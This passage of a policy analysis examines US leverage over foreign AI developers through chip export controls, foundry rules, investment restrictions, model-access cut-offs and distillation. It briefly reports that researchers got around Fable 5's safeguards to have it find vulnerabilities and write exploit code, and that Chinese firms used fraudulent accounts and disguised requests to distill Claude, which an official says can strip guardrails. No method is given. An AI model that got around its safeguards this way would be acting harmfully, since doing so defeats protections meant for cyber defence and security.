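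Sovereignty is the strongest Dutch objection, though the Netherlands' own record weakens it a little. ChinaTalk points out that the Netherlands and Japan have implicitly accepted American use of the foreign direct product rule to stop the smuggling of banned machines through other countries. Using the rule against the Dutch government's own licensing decisions is a much larger step. It might well get ASML to comply, but it would give other European companies a good reason to design American parts out of their products, and US leverage depends on those parts.

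### How TSMC made chips for Huawei

The machines give the United States influence over foundries. After a failure at TSMC, BIS used that influence to make foundries check their own customers.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC traced it to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

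Government officials told Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into a processor. Huawei's next model, the Ascend 910C, uses two of them, so the order was enough for up to a million processors before packaging losses. Huawei thus seems to have obtained about as many processors as BIS later approved for all of China, though each was somewhat weaker than an H200. It did so through a single customer that TSMC had not investigated well enough.

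TSMC had little reason to break the rules knowingly, given what it would lose. But a foundry receives a design as a set of geometric patterns and can't easily tell who will use the finished chip. Before 2025 it relied mostly on what the customer told it, so Huawei could get chips made through a customer willing to lie. BIS can fine a company without proving intent, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

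### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless one of a few specified kinds of evidence shows otherwise. The presumption covers chips made with a 16-nanometre or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, which includes the main processors in modern phones and laptops.

A foundry can overcome the presumption in several ways. For example, if BIS has approved the chip's designer, the foundry can rely on the designer's own account of the chip's performance. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, most of them American, including Nvidia, Apple, Amazon and Tesla. The few foreign companies included Infineon, MediaTek and Sony. Approval means only that BIS trusts a company to describe its designs truthfully, and the company's AI chips are still subject to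 the licence rules.

For other designers, the foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process fits into each square millimetre. Nvidia's H100, at 814 square millimetres and about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, has roughly 80 billion. The presumption no longer applies if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion and either the foundry packages it outside China or an approved packaging company does so. Under the rule as issued, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

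The test is crude, but a foundry can carry it out without trusting the customer. TSMC would have had to count the transistors in Sophgo's chip however Sophgo described it. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, has TSMC make a 3-nanometre phone processor with 19 billion transistors, which is well below the limit. The requirement that a trusted company package the chip also matters, because a customer could otherwise order several small dies and join them into a large processor in China.

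Foundries must also vet less familiar designers more thoroughly and report on them to BIS. As issued, the rule treated designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries as authorised until 13 April 2026. After that, they had to have applied for approval to keep that status. A new company therefore has to do more paperwork than Apple before a foundry will take its order, and a cautious foundry might turn away a small customer to avoid the extra work.

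### Designing an AI chip outside the United States

If Mistral designed an inference chip to replace its GB300s and had TSMC make it, TSMC would have to treat the chip as controlled. That classification would be correct, since any serious competitor to Nvidia's processors would exceed the control thresholds. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, delivering the chip to France would have required a licence or a licence exception, but since November 2026 neither is required. The chip would still be subject to the EAR because of how TSMC made it, so Mistral would need American permission to sell it in Malaysia or to supply it to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

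Since November, TSMC has needed a licence to send a designer in Singapore an AI chip that the designer created. TSMC must presume that any advanced chip is an AI chip until the designer gets approval or passes the transistor test.

| Designer's headquarters and delivery address | Phone processor with 19 billion transistors | AI chip above the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| France | No AI-chip licence | No AI-chip licence |
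| Singapore | No AI-chip licence if a trusted company packages it | Licence required |
| China | No AI-chip licence if a trusted company packages it | Licence required, presumption of denial |

The case-by-case review that BIS introduced for the H200 would not help the Chinese designer, because a chip it designs for its own use is not sold in the United States.

The licence exception that remains from the Diffusion Rule should make it easier for TSMC to send unfinished processors to, for example, a packaging plant in Malaysia. Without the exception, the plant would need a licence like any other Malaysian buyer.

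A foreign chip designer depends on American software even before its design reaches the foundry. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions about six weeks later as part of a trade deal. A French company has no particular reason to expect the same treatment, but the episode showed how quickly Washington could stop a design project without restricting any chipmaking machines.

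Mistral could not solve the problem by having its chip made in Europe either. TSMC and three European companies are building a foundry in Dresden that is due to start production in 2027, but they plan to make 28-nanometre to 12-nanometre chips there, several generations behind the GB300.

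## American investors and US investment rules

AI developers usually spend more on chips, data centres and staff than they earn from customers, so they have to keep finding investors. Many of the funds willing to put hundreds of millions of dollars into one young company are American. These funds can invest freely in a typical French or Canadian developer because current US rules on investment abroad apply only to companies with close ties to China.

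### Who funds foreign developers

The American venture capital firms Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst led Mistral's first three funding rounds, in that order, in 2023 and 2024. ASML led the next one, in September 2025, when Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company, so the round's American investors supplied at most 24% of the money.

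Samsung's round in September 2026 valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. One co-lead was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has roughly €5 billion. The European Commission set up the fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). The other co-lead, PSG Equity, is American. Mistral named 23 investors without disclosing how much each invested, and about ten of them are headquartered in the United States. The new shares make up about 14% of the company, so the American funds that invested early probably still own a good deal of it.

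Other well-known developers have a similar mix of investors.

| Developer | Round | Amount | Lead investors | American participants include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing (Germany, military AI) | June 2025 | €600 million | Prima Materia, the firm of Spotify founder Daniel Ek | Accel, General Catalyst, Lightspeed |
| Cohere (Canada) | August 2025 | $500 million | Inovia and Radical Ventures, both Canadian | AMD, Nvidia, Salesforce |
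| Mistral (France) | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Nvidia |
| Black Forest Labs (Germany, image models) | December 2025 | $300 million | Salesforce Ventures and AMP, both American | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Nvidia |
| Synthesia (Britain, AI video) | January 2026 | $200 million | GV, which belongs to Google's parent company | Accel, Kleiner Perkins, Nvidia |
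| Mistral (France) | September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity | BlackRock, Nvidia, Salesforce |

Sakana AI of Tokyo raised about $135 million in November 2025 from the Japanese bank MUFG and several American funds. Google and Nvidia own shares in Israel's AI21 Labs.

American investors took part in all six rounds in the table but led only two of them outright. The table covers prominent companies and isn't a representative sample. The American share of each round can't be calculated precisely because developers rarely publish what each investor paid. American investors clearly supplied a minority of the money in Mistral's 2025 round and probably a majority in Black Forest Labs' round.

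### How American shareholders gain influence

An investor with a board seat votes on budgets, large contracts and the choice of chief executive. Directors are supposed to act in the company's interest, whoever appointed them, so an American director can't simply follow Washington's wishes. But American directors have to obey US law even when they sit on a foreign board. US Treasury regulations bar an American director of a French company from approving an investment in a Chinese developer that an American company could not make. The director can avoid liability by staying out of the negotiations, the documents and the vote.

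Investors probably get more influence from the next funding round than from their votes. Mistral has raised money five times in just over three years. If an existing shareholder declines to invest again, new investors will want to know why.

Some American funds also prefer to invest in American companies, so foreign founders set up a parent company in Delaware. The parent is subject to US law wherever it operates, even if the founders still work in Paris. A listing on an American stock exchange brings US disclosure rules, and since 2020 the stock market regulator has been able to bar trading in Chinese companies whose auditors it cannot inspect. A sale to an American buyer creates the strongest tie to the US. Google bought the London developer DeepMind in 2014 and has owned its research ever since.

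None of this gives the US government direct control over a developer such as Mistral. To cut off its funding informally, officials would have to persuade several competing funds to give up a profitable investment. To do so by law, they would need a new act of Congress or a presidential emergency order, because existing investment restrictions name particular countries and France is not one of them. BIS can add a country to its chip licensing list much more easily.

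### The rules in force since January 2025

Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025, under an executive order President Biden signed in August 2023. It restricts American investors rather than the companies they invest in, so it raises fewer of the jurisdictional objections that foreign governments make to export controls.

The rules apply to any "US person", which means an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organised under US law (including its foreign branches), or anybody in the United States. An American partner in a London fund is a US person, and so is a French citizen who manages a fund from New York. An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making investments that would be illegal for the parent.

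The company receiving the money must have a connection to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A company meets this test if its headquarters, main office or legal registration is there, or if Chinese persons own at least half of it. A company elsewhere can also meet it if it holds a stake in Chinese businesses of the relevant kind and they account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending.

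For an AI developer, the main test is then how many operations it used to train its models:

- Above 10^23 operations, the investor must notify Treasury within 30 days after completing the deal.
- Above 10^25 operations, the investment is illegal. The limit is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Regardless of computing power, Americans may not invest in a covered company that develops AI for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, and they must report investments in covered companies that develop AI for cybersecurity or controlling robots. A deal that would otherwise need only a notification is illegal if the company is on the Entity List.

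DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is a useful example. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The training compute for DeepSeek's V3 was 33 times the notification threshold but a third of the prohibition threshold. If V3 had been DeepSeek's largest model and no other prohibition applied, an American fund could have bought a stake and notified Treasury afterwards.

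The rules have several large exceptions. Americans may buy publicly traded shares on any exchange if they get only the usual rights of a minority shareholder. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so Americans can buy its shares even if the rules would have kept them out of a private funding round. Americans may also put up to $2 million into a foreign venture fund as a passive partner, or more if the fund promises by contract not to use their money for restricted deals. Ordinary bank loans are also exempt.

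Treasury received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In 2024, it had used 318 a year as a theoretical upper limit. The low number may mean that American investors had largely stopped investing in Chinese AI and chips, but Treasury was also monitoring deals that investors might have failed to report.

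### Manus

The case of Manus tested these rules almost immediately. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). That spring, the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect.

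Treasury then questioned Benchmark about the deal. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rules did not apply, partly because Butterfly Effect was registered in the Cayman Islands and partly because it built on other companies' models instead of training its own. The first argument looks weak, since the rules cover a company whose main office is in China, wherever it is registered. The second is stronger, because under the regulations a company that uses someone else's model "develops" an AI system only if it does something like designing or substantively modifying that model. Manus relied on Claude, from the American developer Anthropic, but its team had also fine-tuned models from Alibaba, and that fine-tuning might count as substantive modification.

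In the summer Manus moved to Singapore, closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff there. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way to bypass US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies. If so, American capital was valuable enough to make a promising developer leave its home country. But Manus also needed American AI models and foreign customers, which were easier to get from Singapore.

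Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion. The outbound rules allow an American company to buy out all the Chinese owners of a business, as long as the business no longer counts as Chinese afterwards. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. It also said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The rules therefore made it easier for Meta to buy the whole company than for Benchmark to buy a small part.

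The Chinese government stopped the deal instead. It opened an investigation soon after the announcement, and in the spring of 2026 its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. By then, Manus was a Singapore company with an American owner, but its founders were Chinese and its early shareholders included Tencent, so Beijing had other ways to apply pressure. Meta also had a reason to comply, since it had earned about $18 billion from customers in China in 2024, mostly advertisers.

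By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, as Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order*. That month The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that Tencent and two investment firms, HSG and ZhenFund, would join a $2 billion buyback. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. On 11 August it told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete data some of them had created since Meta's purchase. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported the next day that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought the company back. By September its founding team was running it again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

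American money helped attract Manus away from China but could not keep the company out of Chinese ownership. If Manus reincorporates in China, it will have much more difficulty raising money from American investors and will depend more on Tencent.

### The 2025 law and Treasury's proposal

On 18 December 2025, shortly before Meta's purchase, Congress gave the outbound programme a permanent legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act extends the programme to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to supercomputing and hypersonic systems. Treasury proposed new regulations on 22 October 2026 and took comments until 7 December. It must issue the final version by 13 March 2027. The 2025 rules stay in force until then, and the new ones will not apply retroactively, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*,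 by the law firm Wiley.

The proposal would abolish the computing thresholds. It would bar Americans from investing in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", the administration's term for AI, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* says the definition includes anything that runs on a model, from agent software to robots and drones. Deals of up to $50,000 and many financial investments, including stock purchases, would remain exempt, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

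In 2024 the US Treasury Department considered restricting the whole AI sector but decided against it, because it expected a much greater economic cost and wanted to spare purely commercial software. Rhodium Group attributes the reversal to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models with any single benchmark for long. That is a fair criticism of the old thresholds, but the proposed ban seems too broad. It would stop an American from investing in a Chinese start-up that makes AI scheduling software for dentists, which is hard to justify on security grounds.

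Treasury also proposed to close the gap that Manus had exposed. A company would count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China, or if a Chinese citizen or organisation could direct its management. Under that definition, Benchmark would have found it much harder to argue that its investment was exempt. Read literally, the second test might cover a developer in Paris whose chief executive is a Chinese citizen, even if it has no office, owner or customer in China. American funds would then have to ask European companies about their managers' nationality, and those companies could not easily act on the answer without breaking discrimination law.

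The proposal would also require American executives at foreign companies to personally report any notifiable deal they direct. At present they only have to stay out of prohibited deals. Rhodium Group expects the administration to press trading partners to adopt similar rules, because European and other foreign investors could otherwise make the investments that Americans have to give up.

### Foreign stakes in American companies

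The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which Treasury chairs, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business, and some smaller stakes in businesses that have sensitive technology or personal data. The committee can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations, almost three years after the company bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers.

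Mistral might need approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to buy an American start-up. If Mistral moved its parent company to Delaware to please American investors, Samsung would become a foreign shareholder in an American business, and its next investment in Mistral might also need CFIUS approval.

Treasury has been planning quicker reviews for investors it already knows, and asked for comments in February 2026 in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). A year earlier, a presidential memorandum had promised a fast track for investors from allied countries, on condition that they avoided partnerships with US adversaries. That condition could give Washington influence over European and Asian companies that want to invest in America, even if they don't need American money. CFIUS, the committee that conducts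 these reviews, also reviews Gulf investors in American AI companies.

### How replaceable is American money?

Mistral's last two rounds, led by ASML and Samsung, suggest that a strong European developer can raise billions without an American firm as the main lead investor, although the American firm PSG Equity co-led the second. Money is also much easier to replace than chips, because a billion euros buys the same number of GB300s whether it comes from Seoul or California. The US Treasury Department conceded in 2024 that investors from other countries, including some that are not US allies, might replace Americans in the deals it prohibited.

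Some of the non-American investors that could replace American ones still depend on the United States. ASML needs American components and Samsung needs American chipmaking machines, so both have strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. If the US government wanted to pressure Mistral through its shareholders, it might find ASML easier to influence than an American venture fund, which buys nothing that needs an export licence.

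Public funds don't have this weakness, but they are small. The whole Scaleup Europe Fund would pay for less than two rounds the size of Mistral's latest, and it also has to invest in other European technology companies. Sovereign wealth funds have far more to spend, and Singapore's Temasek has already invested in Black Forest Labs.

Developers can also borrow or rely on their own income. Banks financed Mistral's GB300s, and long contracts with customers will help pay for its next data centres. In China, the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early models, so DeepSeek did not need outside investors for them. Revenue is the best substitute because it brings in no new shareholders, but a developer usually has to pay for computing power before its customers pay for the results.

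These sources are enough for a company of Mistral's size, but they may not be enough for one that wants to match the leading American developers. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, between eight and nine times as much as Mistral raised in September. Capital on that scale exists outside the United States, since SoftBank of Japan has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI. But a European developer would have to persuade investors like SoftBank that its returns would be as good as those of an American company.

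In 2024 Treasury listed managerial help, access to talent and markets, and greater prominence among the benefits that come with American investors' money. A start-up may find these harder to replace than the money, particularly if it hopes to sell in the United States. These benefits help explain why founders still seek American funds when they have other offers.

Even so, American capital gives Washington little leverage over a developer that has already received it. A fund can refuse to join the next round, but it cannot normally demand its money back, and the company may already have spent it on chips. American investors have the most influence when a developer is running short of cash and has no other offer, and Mistral has not been in that position lately.

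## American customers, cloud services and models

Foreign developers with many American customers face continuing pressure to stay on good terms with the United States, because a customer can stop paying when its contract ends, while a shareholder normally can't ask for its money back. Foreign companies also rent American cloud services and use American AI models, and the US government has shown that it can cut off both.

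### What foreign developers earn in the United States

Few developers publish their American revenue. Mistral gets about 60% of its revenue from Europe and the other 40% from American and other non-European clients, according to Nolan (2026) in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* Its annualized revenue was a little over $400 million in early 2026, so American customers accounted for less than about $160 million. The figure may be much lower, since Mensch said in 2025 that growth came mainly from customers in Europe and outside the US, according to The Decoder.

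Mistral could survive losing those customers. In September it raised €3 billion, more than 20 times the most they could have been paying at the start of the year.

Some other developers depend more on American customers. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta had agreed to pay Black Forest Labs about $140 million over two years. That is almost half of what Black Forest Labs raised from investors that December. Cohere would probably struggle without American customers, because its home market, Canada, has less than a tenth of the economic output of the United States. The Chinese developer MiniMax told investors before its Hong Kong listing that it earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China, with the United States among its largest markets. Helsing, which sells mainly to European armed forces, and DeepSeek, which is backed by a hedge fund, would lose much less without American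 customers.

### How the United States can restrict sales

The government's simplest option is to stop buying a foreign developer's AI. Section 1532 of the defence act of December 2025 bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Contractors may not use these systems either, but the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). A similar ban covers work for the intelligence agencies.

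The law firm Freshfields warns that contractors will have to investigate both the origin of an AI system and the ownership of its developer. This could affect companies with no Chinese owners. For instance, American defence contractors might refuse to buy a translation tool that a Japanese firm built on DeepSeek's open weights.

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. Developers from friendly countries face a milder disadvantage. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, which gives an agency a reason to prefer OpenAI to France's Mistral.

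The Commerce Department can also stop private purchases. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit deals in information technology from companies tied to a "foreign adversary" if the deals pose an unacceptable security risk. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling software to anyone in the United States. In January 2025 it used the same power to bar Chinese software from internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. France is not a foreign adversary, so the department cannot currently use this power against Mistral.

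The same power would be harder to use against an open-weight model. The order is based on an emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials", and a federal judge relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when she blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using downloaded weights could make a similar argument.

Tariffs put little pressure on AI developers because they apply to goods, and developers mostly sell services over the internet. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 also covers services. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, investigate whether a foreign government's policy unfairly burdens American commerce. If it does, the USTR can restrict that country's services or charge fees on them, even if the companies that pay have done nothing wrong.

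A developer that does business in the United States can also be sued there. Publishers including Condé Nast sued Cohere in New York in February 2025, and Disney and two other studios sued MiniMax in California that September. Both suits allege copyright infringement, for which American courts can award up to $150,000 per work if it was wilful. These suits give Washington little leverage because private companies bring them for their own reasons, but they make the American market riskier for a small developer.

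### The threat against Mistral

On 16 December 2025, less than two weeks after the European Union fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, the USTR threatened to retaliate against European companies. In a post on X, it accused the EU and some member states of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives", as The Jakarta Post (2025) reported. It said if the EU and those states continued, the United States would use "every tool at its disposal", including fees or restrictions on foreign services.

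The post named nine companies that have access to the American market: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. The European Commission replied that its technology rules treat all companies equally, according to TechInformed. The measures under consideration included a Section 301 investigation, and the USTR threatened similar treatment for other countries that copied the EU's approach (Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025)).

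A week later the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. Despite the threat to companies, Mistral still had access to the American market in August 2026, when Nolan listed American clients among its sources of revenue.

Mistral was a strange target. The German software company SAP earns about a third of its revenue in the United States, more than €10 billion a year, so restrictions on SAP would do far more economic damage. Mistral mattered as a target for political reasons, because the French government treats it as a national champion. But the company had little to do with the policies the US government disliked, and Mensch has lobbied to loosen parts of the EU's AI Act. Fees on Mistral's American sales would probably have driven away some of its customers there,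 while helping it persuade European customers that depending on the United States was dangerous.

### Chinese models in American products

The US government has more reason to restrict Chinese models, but their developers often have no American revenue to lose. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the economy already used them widely because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as leading American systems.

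The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the chairmen acknowledged that much of it is hard to track.

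*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including an American programme to build open-weight models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban would take effect only if Congress made it law or persuaded the administration to impose it.

The chairmen compared the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argued that AI models could be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, modify it and put it into another product without saying where it came from. The comparison is only partly convincing. Replacing a model doesn't require replacing physical equipment, and Nolan describes a shift towards systems in which companies can swap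 one model for another. But a company can't replace a model it doesn't know it has, so the chairmen's proposal for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, seems sensible whether or not Congress adopts the ban.

Running a Chinese model on an American server keeps customers' data away from the developer, but it doesn't address the chairmen's other concern, that the model might behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss. Opponents of restrictions emphasise the cost. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower AI costs across many industries, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

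A ban would put little immediate pressure on Chinese developers. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny, so Alibaba would lose users and influence but no revenue from them. That may change, because some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Washington will have more leverage over Chinese developers if they charge Americans more.

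The Chinese developer Zhipu is on the Entity List, but the listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models.

Mistral might gain from a ban on Chinese models. The chairmen found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. An American contractor that had to give up Qwen could consider Mistral's models, which come from a friendly country and can run on the contractor's own servers.

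### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of Claude, released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. The same day it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

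Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and to report serious safeguard failures to it quickly. According to DW, Lutnick's letter tied the end of the restrictions to such commitments.

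Anthropic disputed that the discovery justified the order. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. But if Anthropic was right, the order kept European companies from using an American model for something a Chinese model could also do.

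The legal basis was also contentious. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company that it needs a licence without publishing a rule. BIS had restricted Nvidia's H20 the same way in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the Anthropic letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against helping military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

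The law firm considers the worldwide scope unprecedented. It also points out that the letter treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had said since 2009 that remote use of software was not one. The government could answer that the danger came from what the model could do for a foreign user, whether or not that user received a copy. But the pending Remote Access Security Act weakens BIS's position on this point too.

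An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. That probably removed much of the lawsuit's practical purpose, so the legal question may stay open until BIS sends another letter.

Foreign users should be most worried by the speed of the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Foreign companies can follow the MATCH Act through months of debate in Congress, but they had no warning before they lost access to Fable 5.

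After the cut-off, European politicians drew the conclusion that Mistral had been urging on them. Jordan Bardella, president of France's National Rally, said it was a reminder that AI was a matter of national sovereignty and asked for faster support for Mistral. Mensch said the episode was more hectic for Mistral's customers than for Mistral, which builds its own models. The cut-off showed that Washington could withhold a model from its allies, but it also gave them a strong reason to make themselves less vulnerable to another.

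### Are model weights still under export control?

In November 2026, BIS deleted its special classification for model weights, which the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has also ended. Published weights are generally outside the EAR, so anyone in Paris or Beijing can download an American open-weight model without a licence.

Unpublished weights are probably still subject to the general rules for American software and technology. An American developer that sent them to a company on the Entity List, or to a military user in China, would very likely need a licence. Sending them to an ordinary French buyer requires no licence, but BIS could impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did in June.

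### Who may use the strongest models

American developers also restrict access themselves. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by groups based in countries it doesn't support, including China. Anthropic's policy resembles the BIS affiliates rule but applies even when the owners aren't on the Entity List. Suspending the affiliates rule therefore did not restore access to Claude for a Chinese-owned company in Singapore.

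Developers sometimes choose individually who can use their most capable models. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected partners from the start. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another American developer released its newest models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials, at the government's request. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5 that same day. Early access matters in cyber defence because a bank can use such a model to repair its software before attackers have anything comparable.

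Withholding a model may not give Washington leverage for long. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If other capabilities spread as quickly, the leverage would last a few months.

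### Distillation

One way for a developer to catch up is distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers so that it produces similar ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. But the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and those terms apply equally to Mistral and DeepSeek.

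Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match, so volume alone would not have exposed most of the accounts. In April the White House made similar accusations, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distillation could also remove a model's guardrails (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

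In September, a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's current name abroad). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

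An advisory imposes no penalty. American developers can close accounts, but a customer can return through a reseller or a new false identity, and suing a company with few assets in the United States may achieve little. The House chairmen want the government to penalize developers that extract capabilities in this way. BIS could do so by adding more of them to the Entity List, although Zhipu has released strong models since being listed.

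The leverage from stricter enforcement would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation can't easily explain efficient engineering such as DeepSeek's, but it can save a developer much of the expensive work of producing good training examples. Cutting off access to American models' outputs would therefore probably slow Chinese developers without stopping them.

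### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

Export controls mostly cover goods, software and technology, while financial sanctions also cover services. Americans may not provide a sanctioned person or company with money, goods or services, including email accounts. Sanctions can therefore cut off access to an American cloud provider even if no chip or file is transferred.

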